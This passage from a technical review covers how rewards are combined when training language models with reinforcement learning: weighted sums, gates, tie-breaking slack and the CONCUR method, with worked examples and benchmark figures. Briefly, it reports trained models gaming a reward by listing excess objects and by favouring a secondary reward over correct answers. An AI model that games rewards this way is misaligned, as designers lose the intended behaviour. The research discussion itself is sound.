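Under GDPO the weight does not cancel in this way. A weight of 0.25 makes the update from such a group a quarter as large, relative to updates from groups that differ in correctness. But nothing in the group counteracts the update, so a lower weight mainly slows the change. If the policy can learn the length reward in 100 steps, it can still learn it fully at the slower rate during a 500-step run.

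Under GRPO, a reward's influence also depends on how hard it is to earn. If half the responses to a prompt earn a reward of 1, its standard deviation is 0.5. If only 5 per cent earn it, the standard deviation is 0.22. By the theorem of Ichihara and colleagues, two such rewards have correlations of 0.92 and 0.40 with the advantage if they are independent and equally weighted. The harder reward would need a weight about 2.3 times as large to have equal influence. This disadvantage shrinks once nearly all responses earn the easy reward, which fits the late recovery of correctness in the maths test. It can't be the whole explanation, because GDPO removes differences in spread and models trained with it still learned length first.

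Liu and colleagues conclude that a designer should change the reward itself, paying for brevity only when the answer is correct.

### When a weighted sum lets one reward decline

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, analyse why training on a combined score can improve some rewards while others get worse. They call this cross-objective interference. Let s be the combined score and η a small step size, and suppose training raises the average of s while a KL penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one. The average of reward m, J_m, then changes by approximately

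$$\Delta J_m\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)\right],$$

where the covariance is taken over the policy's own responses to a prompt. Reward m rises if the responses with higher combined scores also tend to score higher on m, and it falls if they tend to score lower. For a weighted sum,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)=\sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,r_j).$$

The term for m is its weight times its variance, which is never negative. The other terms can be negative, so a large weight on an easy reward that conflicts with m can make the sum negative.

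Suppose accuracy, conciseness and clarity are rewarded separately, each with a weight of 1/3. On a hard prompt, the policy writes one of two responses. The first is correct but long and hard to follow, and scores 1/3 in total. The second is wrong but short and clear, and scores 2/3. Each training step adds η/3 to the log-odds of the wrong answer. Starting from even odds with η = 1, the probability of the wrong answer reaches about 97 per cent after ten steps. The combined score rises throughout while accuracy falls towards zero.

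The covariance depends on the current policy's outputs, so its sign can change during training. A reward may improve at first and decline later even if the reward weights stay fixed.

This rule alone does not explain the early drop in the GRPO maths test. When the two rewards are each 1 or 0 and the length weight is no greater than the correctness weight, a correct answer never totals less than a wrong one, so the covariance between correctness and the total cannot be negative on any prompt. But the rule assumes that training can adjust the probabilities for each prompt separately. A neural network shares parameters across prompts, so a policy that learns to write less on one problem probably writes less on others too, including those where extra reasoning led to the right answer. Lu and Jiang also give a condition for updates to shared parameters, which depends on how the gradients of the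 rewards align.

They trained three small Qwen models on maths problems with the same three kinds of reward. They tried fixed weights, changing weights and several methods that combine gradients, and every established method sacrificed at least one reward on some models. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, however, could improve on all three rewards under the same procedures. The outcome therefore depends on the model as well as the weights, so copying weights from one project to another is risky.

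### What changing the weights during training can repair

Dynamic weighting adjusts the weights during training. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, give two arguments for it. Rewards differ in difficulty, so fixed weights keep directing effort to those the policy has already mastered. Fixed weights can also miss some compromises. If three policies score (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.45) on two rewards, none is worse than another on both, but no choice of weights gives the third the highest weighted score. A policy that alternated evenly between the first two would average 0.5 on each reward and beat the third, so this limitation matters only if the network cannot learn to alternate.

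One of their methods multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is higher when the latest version of the policy achieves a combination of scores that no earlier version matched. Under GRPO with most weight on accuracy, average accuracy rose from 83.2 to 85.0 per cent and responses became shorter. With equal weights, average accuracy fell from 83.2 to 82.5 per cent. The factor cancels out in the standard GRPO formula, so these differences may be due to chance if the team used that formula. It does not cancel out in the other two training algorithms they tested.

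Lu and Jiang's method, Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation, addresses the cause they identified by tracking the covariance between each reward and the training signal, and raising a reward's weight when its covariance falls below a target. They set the target at 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for each of the other two rewards. The weight on accuracy grew fastest. The method achieved a better balance than the methods it was compared with, although on two of the three models a method with learned multipliers was slightly more accurate at step 500. Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation can help only when some set of weights improves every reward. No such set exists in the example with two responses, because a weight on accuracy large enough to favour the correct answer makes conciseness and clarity decline.

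*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* reduces a reward's influence as the policy approaches the highest possible score. It starts from GDPO and multiplies each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the reward's batch average as a share of its range and γ controls the strength of the reduction. If γ is 1, a format reward at 95 per cent has its weight multiplied by 0.05 and a correctness reward at 40 per cent has its weight multiplied by 0.6, so the weight on correctness rises twelvefold relative to the weight on format. This counteracts GDPO's heavy penalty for rare violations.

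The paper compares several methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with rewards for correctness and length and a cap of 4,096 tokens per response. Average accuracy on four maths tests was 47.8 per cent before training, 33.2 per cent after GRPO and 42.6 per cent after GDPO. The saturation-based weights reached 49.9 per cent, the only result above the untrained model. Responses averaged 856 tokens with these weights, compared with 487 for GDPO. Two methods that set weights from the variance or agreement of the rewards did worse than plain GDPO, at about 40 per cent each. Whether changing the weights improves results therefore depends heavily on the rule used to change them.

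The saturation rule does not protect earlier gains, so a mastered reward can decline after its weight falls if it conflicts with other rewards. A reward that the policy cannot improve, perhaps because its scores are noisy, also keeps a large weight, because the formula counts the whole distance to the maximum as room for progress.

A more serious problem for a priority order is that the rule responds to progress, not importance. On easy prompts where correctness is at 95 per cent and format at 60 per cent, the factors are 0.05 and 0.4 when γ is 1. If the two rewards started with equal weights, format then has eight times the influence of correctness, even if the designer ranked correctness first.

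## Paying a secondary reward only when the primary one is met

A gate pays a secondary reward only when a higher-ranked reward reaches a threshold. With p for the primary reward, s for the secondary one and t for the threshold, Liu and colleagues replace s with

$$\tilde{s}=\begin{cases}s & \text{if } p\ge t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the running example, the wrong answer C beat the correct answer D because C was shorter. Suppose the designer gives the length reward only to correct answers and keeps the equal weights. C loses its length reward of 0.9375, and the other three totals stay the same. The GDPO column again shows the sum before the batch step.

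| Response | Total without gate | Total with gate | GRPO advantage | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.625 | 2.625 | +1.18 | +1.89 |
| B | 2.25 | 2.25 | +0.57 | +0.63 |
| C | 1.9375 | 1 | −1.49 | −2.52 |
| D | 1.75 | 1.75 | −0.26 | 0.00 |

Both methods now rank the responses A, B, D, C, as the designer intended.

C still totals 1 because of its format point, which is more than the 0.75 a correct 10,000-token answer in broken format would get. A chain of gates prevents this by adding the format reward only when the answer is correct, and the length reward only when the format is also good. The totals are then 2.625 for A, 2.25 for B, 1 for D and 0 for C.

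A correct answer always ranks above a wrong one if correctness is scored 1 or 0, every other reward is given only for correct answers, and none of those other rewards can be negative. This holds for any positive weights. It also holds when GDPO normalises each reward separately, because a wrong answer gets the lowest possible value of every secondary reward.

### Four ways to treat a failed response

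Designers have used at least four rules for a response that falls short on the primary reward.

| Design | Response falls short | Response reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | No secondary reward | Full secondary reward |
| RDPO | Secondary reward capped at the primary score | Full secondary reward |
| Kimi k1.5 | No bonus for brevity, but a penalty for length | Bonus for brevity or penalty for length |
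| Llama 2 | Safety score only | Helpfulness score only |

*CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) uses the gate from Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization (RDPO; Bai and colleagues, 2026) and describes it as follows. All scores run from 0 to 1, and a response passes if its primary score is at least 1/2. A passing response keeps its whole secondary reward, and a failing one gets the smaller of its primary and secondary scores as its secondary reward. For example, a program that passes 40 per cent of its tests and scores 0.9 for brevity gets a brevity reward of 0.4, whereas the zeroing rule would give it 0. If the primary reward can only be 0 or 1, the cap and the zeroing rule give the same result.

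When the primary score is below the threshold, capping the secondary reward preserves some of its signal but protects the priority order less well than zeroing it. Suppose the threshold is half the tests. A program that passes 45 per cent of its tests and scores 0.9 for brevity has its brevity reward capped at 0.45, so its total is 0.9. A program that passes half its tests and scores 0.2 for brevity totals only 0.7, so it ranks lower even though it meets the threshold. With zeroing, the totals are 0.45 and 0.7, and the program that meets the threshold ranks higher.

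Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI described in January 2025, scored length relative to the other responses in the group. With ℓ for a response's length, the score is

$$\lambda=0.5-\frac{\ell-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}},$$

which runs from +0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A correct answer received λ, and a wrong answer received λ or 0, whichever was smaller. A wrong answer could therefore never gain from being short, but it could lose up to half a point for being long.

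This matters most when every answer in a group is wrong. If four wrong answers have 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 9,000 tokens, the zeroing rule gives them equal rewards, so the policy learns nothing about length. Kimi's rule gives them 0, 0, 0 and −0.5, so training still discourages the longest attempt at a problem the policy cannot yet solve. The Kimi team found that the length reward could slow early learning and left it out at the start of training.

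Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models (2023) with two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The reward was the safety score if that score was below 0.15 or if the team had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe response. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. On untagged prompts, the safety score therefore stopped affecting the reward once it reached 0.15, much as a constraint stops affecting optimisation once the policy meets it.

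Because the switch replaces one score with another instead of adding them, it can give a safer response a lower reward. A response with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while one with a safety score of 0.90 and a helpfulness score of 0.10 gets 0.10. This can happen only when the safer response scores below 0.15 for helpfulness, as an unhelpful refusal might.

### What gating the length reward did to accuracy

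In the maths test with a 4,000-token limit, lowering the weight on length never brought DeepSeek-R1-7B back to its original accuracy on AIME. Liu and colleagues then repeated the training with a length reward that only correct answers could earn. These are the results with equal weights, on AIME alone and averaged over all five tests:

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME over limit | Average accuracy | Average over limit |
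|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.4% | 4.9% |

With GDPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, to above the untrained model's level. But putting correctness first also raised the share of responses over the limit by 12.1 points, so about one AIME response in eight now breaks a limit that the ungated model almost always kept. A designer who only wants shorter answers would probably accept this, since the untrained model exceeded the limit far more often, but one who needs every response to stay within 4,000 tokens would not.

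The trade-off was worse under GRPO, where the share of over-length responses was 27.1 points higher but accuracy on AIME was only 3.1 points higher. Average accuracy did not change, because small losses on three easier tests cancelled the gain. The accuracy differences are also modest for the size of the exam. A difference of 4.6 points is about 22 responses, and Liu and colleagues do not report how much results varied between training runs for this comparison.

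The gate helps because it removes the incentive to give short answers on problems where every answer is wrong. The training curves fit this explanation, because correctness dipped less at the start with the gate than without it.

GDPO's lower share of over-length responses may come from how it treats rare successes. Suppose eight of sixteen answers are correct and only one of those is within the length limit. Under GRPO, the gap in advantage between the short correct answer and a long correct one is the same as the gap between a long correct answer and a wrong one. Under GDPO, the first gap is about twice the second, so training favours the short correct answer more strongly.

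The weight on length also had more effect behind the gate, as these AIME results show:

| Weight on gated length | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Under GRPO, each reduction in the weight led to higher accuracy and more over-length responses, which is how a weight should behave. Under GDPO, almost all the change in length came with the first reduction, and AIME accuracy did not improve. GDPO's average accuracy over the five tests rose only from 70.4 per cent at the highest weight to 71.2 per cent at the lowest. Liu and colleagues describe the gated weights as more predictable, a description that fits the GRPO results better than the GDPO ones.

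They also used a gate in a coding experiment, where a program earned the length reward only if it passed every test. When they added an ungated reward for code that runs without errors, training with GDPO led to fewer errors on all four test sets, but the share of tests passed also fell on all four, by up to 3.3 points. With GRPO, that share rose on three of the four sets. It is therefore unclear whether the extra reward also needed a gate.

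### Whether format or correctness should come first

So far correctness has opened the gate, but some designers give that role to format. Batra, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SpatialThinker*, train models to answer multiple-choice questions about where objects are in an image. Before it answers, the model must list the relevant objects, their positions and their relations in a form that a program can read. If the format is invalid, the total reward is zero. If it is valid, the reward is

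$$0.1+0.2\,r_{\text{count}}+0.5\,r_{\text{accuracy}}+0.2\,r_{\text{accuracy}}\,r_{\text{spatial}}.$$

The count reward is higher when the model lists about the right number of objects and relations, and the spatial reward is higher when it places the objects accurately. Accuracy is 1 or 0, so the last term rewards placement only when the answer is correct. A correct answer in valid format scores at least 0.6, and a wrong one at most 0.3. A correct answer in invalid format scores 0, so a single missing bracket puts it below every wrong answer in valid format.

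Batra and colleagues report that models trained without the accuracy gate favoured the spatial reward over correct answers. This supports placing the spatial reward behind accuracy, but it does not show that format should come before accuracy. Their complete reward improved the 7-billion-parameter model by an average of 7.7 per cent over fourteen benchmarks, compared with 4.4 per cent for training on accuracy alone. Because the complete reward adds several rewards at once, this comparison does not isolate the effect of their order.

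They also found that a gate does not prevent every kind of reward hacking. Without the count reward, models listed far too many objects to increase the chance of a match. A gate on accuracy cannot stop this when the answer is correct.

There is good reason to put format first when nothing else can be scored without it. For example, a program cannot measure the positions of objects in a list it cannot read. *Models Under SCOPE* (2026) has a similar reason to put its other rewards behind a format gate, because a program must compare its model's predictions with known results. The reason is much weaker for the missing tags in response D, because the program can still find and check the answer.

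Format-first gates also depend on the policy learning the format quickly. Before training, the smaller model in the tool-calling experiment used the correct format only 4.74 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 82 per cent of groups of four responses would contain no valid format. A format-first gate would give every response in those groups a reward of zero, so the model would learn nothing from a correct choice of function.

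Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, take the opposite approach. A wrong answer earns zero however good its reasoning looks. For a correct answer, another language model divides the reasoning into steps and labels each one as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversion or an error. The reward is

$$Q=u\cdot\prod_k(1-\lambda_k r_k)\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\ln(N+1)},$$

where u is the share of useful steps, r_k is the share of each unwanted kind, λ_k is the penalty for that kind and N is the number of steps. The last factor, with strength α, favours shorter reasoning. Shortening an answer raises the reward only if enough of the useful reasoning remains.

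This design gives no reward for correctness alone, so a correct answer with poor reasoning scores little more than a wrong one. Suppose two correct answers receive 0.6 and 0.1 and two wrong answers receive 0. GRPO gives the weaker correct answer an advantage of −0.30, so training makes it less likely. Adding 1 to the reward for each correct answer would raise the weaker one's advantage to +0.61. Both designs rank the answers in the same order, but only the second reinforces both correct answers.

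Liu, Xu and colleagues applied the gated reward in the second of two training stages. With one set of training problems, this stage raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 65.86 to 66.35 per cent and cut its responses from 6,948 to 5,815 tokens. With another set, accuracy rose from 62.36 to 64.79 per cent and responses shortened from 6,245 to 5,994 tokens. Correctness-first training can therefore shorten reasoning without lowering average accuracy, but it is unclear how much the gate contributed because the comparison did not include a version in which wrong answers could also earn the reasoning reward.

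Neither *SpatialThinker* nor *SCOPE-RL* compares the two orders on the same rewards. The stronger argument for putting format first is therefore practical, and it applies only to formats that the scoring program needs.

### How a gate can reverse its own order

A gate reverses the intended order if its two cases pay the wrong sums. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas, which a judge model marks against nine yes-or-no checks. Five are primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, awareness of risks, and method. The other four are secondary: layout, writing, innovation and length. With P and S for the number of primary and secondary checks that an idea meets, the printed formula is

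$$r=\begin{cases}P & \text{if } P\ge 4\\ P+S & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The stated aim is to stop secondary checks from diluting the signal once an idea meets nearly all the primary ones. But the formula takes away the secondary points at exactly the moment the idea reaches the threshold:

| Primary checks met | Secondary checks met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
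| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |

An idea that meets three primary checks and all the secondary ones earns 7 points, more than a perfect idea. If the policy fixes one more primary fault in that idea, the reward falls to 4. An idea that meets only one primary check can tie with a perfect one. Swapping the two cases would give an ordinary gate, in which an idea earns secondary points only after it meets four primary checks.

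The trained model nevertheless met more of the five primary checks than the untrained one. Its first drafts met an average of 1.45, up from 1.08, and its revised ideas met 3.17, up from 2.68. If the training code follows the printed formula, this improvement is weak evidence for the priority rule. First drafts would seldom meet four primary checks, and below four the reward is the sum of all nine checks, so each further primary check still adds a point.

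*EvoIdeator* also attributes the model's poor compliance with length limits to the priority of the primary checks. That explanation can apply only to ideas that reached the threshold, because below it the length check counts as much as any primary check.

Even a correctly written gate can let the secondary reward outweigh the primary one when the primary reward has more than two values. Suppose a reward for brevity is added only if a program passes at least half the tests. A program that passes 60 per cent and scores 1 for brevity totals 1.6, while one that passes 90 per cent and scores 0 for brevity totals 0.9. Both programs meet the threshold, so the two rewards trade off against each other as in any weighted sum.

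Leng and colleagues measured how often this happens in training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GDPO on maths, code, instruction following and writing, using RDPO's gate. For writing, the primary reward was a weighted share of the criteria that a response met, and the gated rewards were length and a reward model's score. On writing, the share of variation that went against the primary reward's ranking grew to more than half for both gated rewards.

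Within each group, their remedy replaces the normalised scores for the gated rewards with the closest set of scores that never falls as the primary reward rises. For example, suppose three responses have primary scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and normalised secondary scores of +0.9, −1.1 and +0.2. The first two secondary scores are in the wrong order, so both become their average, −0.1. The third is already higher and stays at +0.2.

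On its own, giving the secondary reward only when the primary one is met raised writing scores by at least 4.5 points over GDPO on each of three models. Part of the gain may come from the preferences of the judge model, which also supplied the training reward, but a second judge also favoured the version trained with this rule on all three models. Like any strict priority order, the rule also lets tiny differences in a noisy primary score decide whether the secondary reward counts.

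### The jump at the threshold and the lack of early signal

A gate makes the total reward jump when the primary score reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and a secondary score of 0.9, a response with a primary score of 0.49 gets a total reward of 0.49, and one with a primary score of 0.50 gets 1.40. RDPO's cap narrows the jump by raising the first response's total to 0.98. If a reward model supplies the primary score, an error of 0.01 can decide whether a response earns the full secondary reward. A well-chosen threshold leaves fewer responses near it but does not remove the jump.

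The other drawback is that few groups contain enough correct responses to compare on the secondary reward when the policy mostly fails, as it does early in training or on hard problems. Suppose the policy solves a problem 5 per cent of the time and writes sixteen responses per group. About 44 per cent of groups then contain no correct response, and another 37 per cent contain exactly one. Only about 19 per cent contain at least two, the minimum needed for a comparison.

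Whether a correctness gate is a problem depends on the secondary reward. A policy gains little from learning to be brief on a question it cannot yet answer. But it can learn formatting, such as using the right tags, while its answers are still wrong, and the gate delays this for no clear benefit.

Liu, Xu and colleagues avoid the lack of signal by training for correctness first. In their first stage, if fewer than half of eight responses solve a problem, the policy tries again with a list of easier sub-questions before the main one. It earns credit for a sub-question only if it answers that one and all the earlier ones correctly. If it gets the first two of four right and the third wrong, it earns 0.25, whatever it writes afterwards. Getting all four right earns 0.5, and a correct main answer then brings the total to 1.

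Most of the accuracy gain came from the first stage. On the first set of problems, ordinary GRPO reached 55.80 per cent, the first stage reached 65.86 per cent, and the gated second stage added only 0.49 points. However, the first-stage reward can rank a correct answer below a wrong one. A response that gets the first sub-question wrong but the main answer right earns 0, while one that gets every sub-question right but the main answer wrong earns 0.5. The reward therefore ranks the steps of a solution above the final answer, which is reasonable if the aim is to teach those steps.

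## Tied rewards and what decides between equally correct answers

A lexicographic order uses the second reward only when two responses tie on the first, and how often they tie depends on how the first is scored. A reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so the second reward rarely matters. Scoring correctness as 1 or 0 has the opposite problem, because once the policy reliably solves a prompt, all its responses tie and the lower-ranked rewards alone decide which ones training reinforces.

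### Slack for scores that rarely tie

Slack is the largest difference in the higher-ranked reward that the designer treats as a tie. If helpfulness has a slack of 0.05, responses that score 0.82 and 0.80 tie, and the next reward decides between them.

Comparing responses two at a time in this way can lead to a circle. Suppose helpfulness ranks first with a slack of 0.7, and brevity breaks ties:

| Response | Helpfulness | Brevity |
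|---|---|---|
| K | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| L | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| M | 1.2 | 0.3 |

K and L differ by 0.6 on helpfulness, as do L and M. Both differences are within the slack, so K beats L and L beats M on brevity. K and M differ by 1.2, which is more than the slack, so M beats K on helpfulness. A single reward cannot reproduce this ranking, because it would have to score K above itself.

Skalse and colleagues measure slack from the best option instead of between pairs. Their algorithm keeps every option whose first reward is within the slack of the highest, compares only those options on the second reward, and so on. Here the highest helpfulness is 1.2, so K drops out and L beats M on brevity. This avoids the circle, but the choice now depends on which options are present. Without M, the highest helpfulness is 0.6, so K stays in and beats L. A GRPO group is a random sample of responses, so under this rule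 training could favour L over K in one group and K over L in the next.

Rounding the scores into fixed bands gives a consistent ranking. If the bands are 0.7 wide and start at zero, K and L share the lowest band and M is in the next, so the order is M, K, L in every group. However, scores of 0.69 and 0.71 fall into different bands although they are almost equal.

A fixed threshold, above which further gains stop counting, also avoids circles. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) uses a journey to explain how a slack differs from a threshold. "At most 20 per cent slower than the fastest route" is a slack, and "within 30 minutes" is a threshold. If the fastest route takes 20 minutes, the slack allows 24 and the threshold allows 30. If the fastest route takes 40 minutes, the slack allows 48, but no route meets the threshold. A slack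 of this kind always leaves some option available, but the designer has to know or estimate the best possible result. *Lexicographically Ordered Multi-Objective Clustering* (Galhotra, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) also defines slack as a proportional departure from the best value of the higher-ranked objective.

Choosing a slack that is both useful and safe is hard. Skalse and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the best policy under the strict order if the slack is smaller than every real difference in value between two actions. A slack that small only absorbs estimation errors, and never lets the policy give up any of the first reward for the second. They acknowledge that designers cannot generally know in advance how small the slack must be.

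For larger slacks, they prove that the policy loses at most τ/(1 − γ) on each of the top two rewards, where τ is the slack and γ is the factor by which each step discounts later rewards. If τ is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the loss can reach 1, because the agent may give up a little reward at every step. Tercan and Prabhu note that the slack values covered by an earlier method's mathematical guarantee were usually too small to express what users wanted. Larger values can work in practice, but without the guarantee.

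### When every answer is correct

Binary rewards tie too often. If a policy solves a prompt 80 per cent of the time, about 17 per cent of its groups of eight contain only correct answers. At a 95 per cent success rate, the figure is 66 per cent. When correctness is the only reward, every advantage in such a group is zero. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths with only this reward, and the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 per cent during the run. That share also includes responses from groups in which every answer was wrong.

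Some training recipes discard groups of answers with tied rewards. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong and samples other prompts to fill the batch. Leng and colleagues drop a group only if its responses are equal on every reward. A group of eight correct answers with different length scores therefore stays in the batch, and length alone determines how those answers rank.

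The priority order itself requires this, since the answers tie on correctness. The trouble is how much normalisation can magnify a small difference in length. Leng and colleagues demonstrate this under GDPO, which normalises each reward within the group before adding them. They compare two groups of eight responses, with equal weights on correctness and length and no length reward for wrong answers:

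- In one group, all eight answers are correct. Seven have the same length score and one scores lower by δ. Correctness contributes zero. The lower length score is 7δ/8 below the group mean, and the standard deviation is δ/√8, so that answer gets −7/√8, or about −2.47.
- In the other group, four answers are correct with a full length score and four are wrong. Each wrong answer gets about −0.94 on correctness and −0.94 on length, or −1.87 in total.

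The gap δ cancels out, so the lower-scoring correct answer gets −2.47 whether the gap is 0.01 or 0.5. Training therefore pushes harder against this correct answer than against a wrong answer in the half-correct group. GDPO's next step, over the batch, does not change this, because it shifts and scales both numbers in the same way.

In the team's experiments, a gap of 0.01 is a small difference in length. Each prompt has a reference length ℓ₀, and a response of length ℓ earns the full length reward up to that point. Beyond it, the reward is

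$$s=\max\left\{0,\ 1-\left(\frac{\ell-\ell_0}{\ell_0}\right)^2\right\}.$$

With a reference length of 1,000 tokens, a response of 1,100 tokens scores 0.99 and one of about 1,707 scores 0.5. If the other seven correct answers stay within 1,000 tokens, either response gets a normalised advantage of −2.47.

The contrast is greater under GRPO, which also gives the longer correct answer −2.47 but gives the wrong answer only −0.94, because it divides the combined reward by that reward's own spread. Lowering the weight on length changes neither number under GRPO, but it does help under GDPO. With a weight below about 0.61, GDPO gives the wrong answer the larger penalty, although length still decides the whole order of the all-correct group.

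### Two conditions on the secondary scores

Leng and colleagues' remedy for reversals, which keeps gated scores from falling as the primary score rises, is one half of their method, CONCUR. The full method imposes two conditions on the normalised scores of each gated reward within a group:

- **Order condition:** a response with a higher primary score never gets a lower secondary score.
- **Equal-score condition:** all responses at the primary reward's maximum get the same secondary score.

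Many sets of scores meet both conditions. CONCUR picks the set with the smallest sum of squared differences from the original scores, a choice called a projection. The algorithm first averages the secondary scores of all responses with the maximum primary score, then averages any neighbouring scores that are still in the wrong order.

The table below shows an invented group of four programs. The primary reward is the share of tests passed, and the secondary reward is based on length. The last two columns show the normalised primary and secondary scores added with equal weights.

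| Program | Tests passed | Length reward | Normalised length score | After averaging at the maximum | After both steps | GDPO total | CONCUR total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.7 | +0.17 | +0.17 | −0.52 | −1.13 | −1.83 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.3 | −1.21 | −1.21 | −0.52 | −1.47 | −0.78 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.6 | −0.17 | +0.52 | +0.52 | +0.61 | +1.30 |
| 4 | 100% | 1.0 | +1.21 | +0.52 | +0.52 | +2.00 | +1.30 |

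GDPO ranks program 2 below program 1, although program 2 passes more tests. CONCUR corrects this and treats the two perfect programs equally, so program 4 gains nothing from being shorter. CONCUR does not normalise the new scores again, because that would enlarge any remaining small differences.

For maths, where an answer is either right or wrong, the order condition changes nothing because the gate already gives wrong answers the lowest secondary score. The equal-score condition has a large effect, because it makes all the secondary scores zero in a group of correct answers and a multiple of the correctness scores in a mixed group. The total is then the correctness score times a factor between 1 and 2 that is the same for the whole group. The length reward can therefore strengthen the push towards correct answers, but it no longer favours short correct answers over long ones.

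This goes further than a lexicographic order, which would use length to choose between correct answers. Leng and colleagues therefore also test an adaptive version, CONCUR-A, which drops the equal-score condition when a secondary reward appears to track the primary one. The standard version, CONCUR-T, always applies both conditions.

CONCUR-A compares pairs of responses that both reach the gate's threshold but have different primary scores. In each group, it takes the share of these pairs that the secondary reward ranks in the same order as the primary reward and subtracts the share it ranks in the opposite order. It averages these differences over training so far. If there are at least 61 differences and their average is more than twice its standard error, the equal-score condition no longer applies to that secondary reward on that task. A binary primary reward never produces such pairs,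 so the condition always applies in maths.

The standard error shrinks as results accumulate, so in practice the rule soon tests only whether the average is positive. On code with Qwen3-8B-Base, the length reward agreed with the test results only 1.1 percentage points more often than it reversed them. CONCUR-A nevertheless removed the condition at 97 per cent of steps, and its code score was 2.4 points below CONCUR-T's. The rule also assumes that a secondary reward that tracks quality among imperfect responses also tracks it among perfect ones, where the primary reward cannot be used to check this.

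### Results on maths, code, instructions and writing

Leng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT on an equal mixture of maths, code, instruction following and writing. Each run lasted 300 steps, with eight responses to each of 512 prompts per step. Every task had a gated length reward, and writing also had a gated reward-model score. They tested the models on 15 benchmarks: six for maths and three for each of the other tasks. These are the scores out of 100 for two of the models:

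| Training | Qwen3-4B maths | Qwen3-4B writing | Qwen3-4B average | OLMo-3-7B maths | OLMo-3-7B writing | OLMo-3-7B average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 41.3 | 62.3 | 54.3 | 50.2 | 58.6 | 53.9 |
| GDPO, gated rewards removed | 49.2 | 57.0 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 49.9 | 57.8 |
| Order condition only | 42.2 | 66.8 | 55.5 | 49.0 | 64.0 | 55.5 |
| CONCUR-T | 48.8 | 68.6 | 58.7 | 56.5 | 61.5 | 59.1 |
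| CONCUR-A | 49.5 | 66.8 | 58.8 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 59.4 |

On all three models, both versions of CONCUR beat GDPO by more than four points on average. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the average rose from 58.4 to 64.0 with CONCUR-T.

Removing the gated rewards raised maths scores by 7.9 to 9.2 points and lowered writing scores by 4.6 to 8.7. The length reward was therefore reducing accuracy on maths, even though only correct answers could earn it. The secondary rewards helped on writing, perhaps because the benchmarks measure some of the same qualities.

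The two conditions improve different tasks. The order condition alone accounts for the gain on writing, where few responses meet every criterion. It left maths scores close to GDPO's because it does not alter the maths training signal. Adding the equal-score condition raised maths scores by 6.6 to 9.0 points and OLMo's code score by 5.5 points. OLMo wrote many programs that passed every test, and under GDPO their length scores had a large influence.

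All-correct groups are only part of the explanation for maths. Leng and colleagues had removed the prompts that the untrained policy solved in all eight attempts. By the end of GDPO training on Qwen3-4B-Base, 16 per cent of the remaining groups were all correct. The equal-score condition also acts in mixed groups, where it stops the length reward from distinguishing between correct answers.

A designer could get much of the maths gain without CONCUR by removing the length reward. On OLMo, removing all the gated rewards beat both versions of CONCUR on maths and code. CONCUR-T outperformed this simpler option by 1.3 to 3.5 points on average, mostly because of better results on writing. Leng and colleagues did not include a run that removed the length reward from maths alone and kept the secondary rewards elsewhere, which would be a closer competitor to CONCUR-T.

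Halving the weight on every gated reward raised Qwen3-4B-Base's maths score by only 1.9 points, compared with 7.9 for removing those rewards. This is because, even with a small weight, length alone determines how answers rank in groups where every answer is correct.

The benchmarks do not measure most of what the length reward was meant to achieve. During training, the length reward for correct maths answers fell under both versions of CONCUR, whereas under GDPO it rose on the two Qwen models. A designer who needs short answers might not want to trade length reward for accuracy, though one who wants accurate answers would.

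The writing results also depend on the judge model, which supplied the training reward as well. With a second judge from another model family, CONCUR-T's writing gain over GDPO fell from 6.3 to 2.2 points on Qwen3-4B-Base and from 2.9 to 0.9 on OLMo. On OLMo, five of the seven existing methods scored higher on writing than either version of CONCUR. CONCUR-T's gain on the average over all benchmarks held up better, at 3.6 to 5.3 points.

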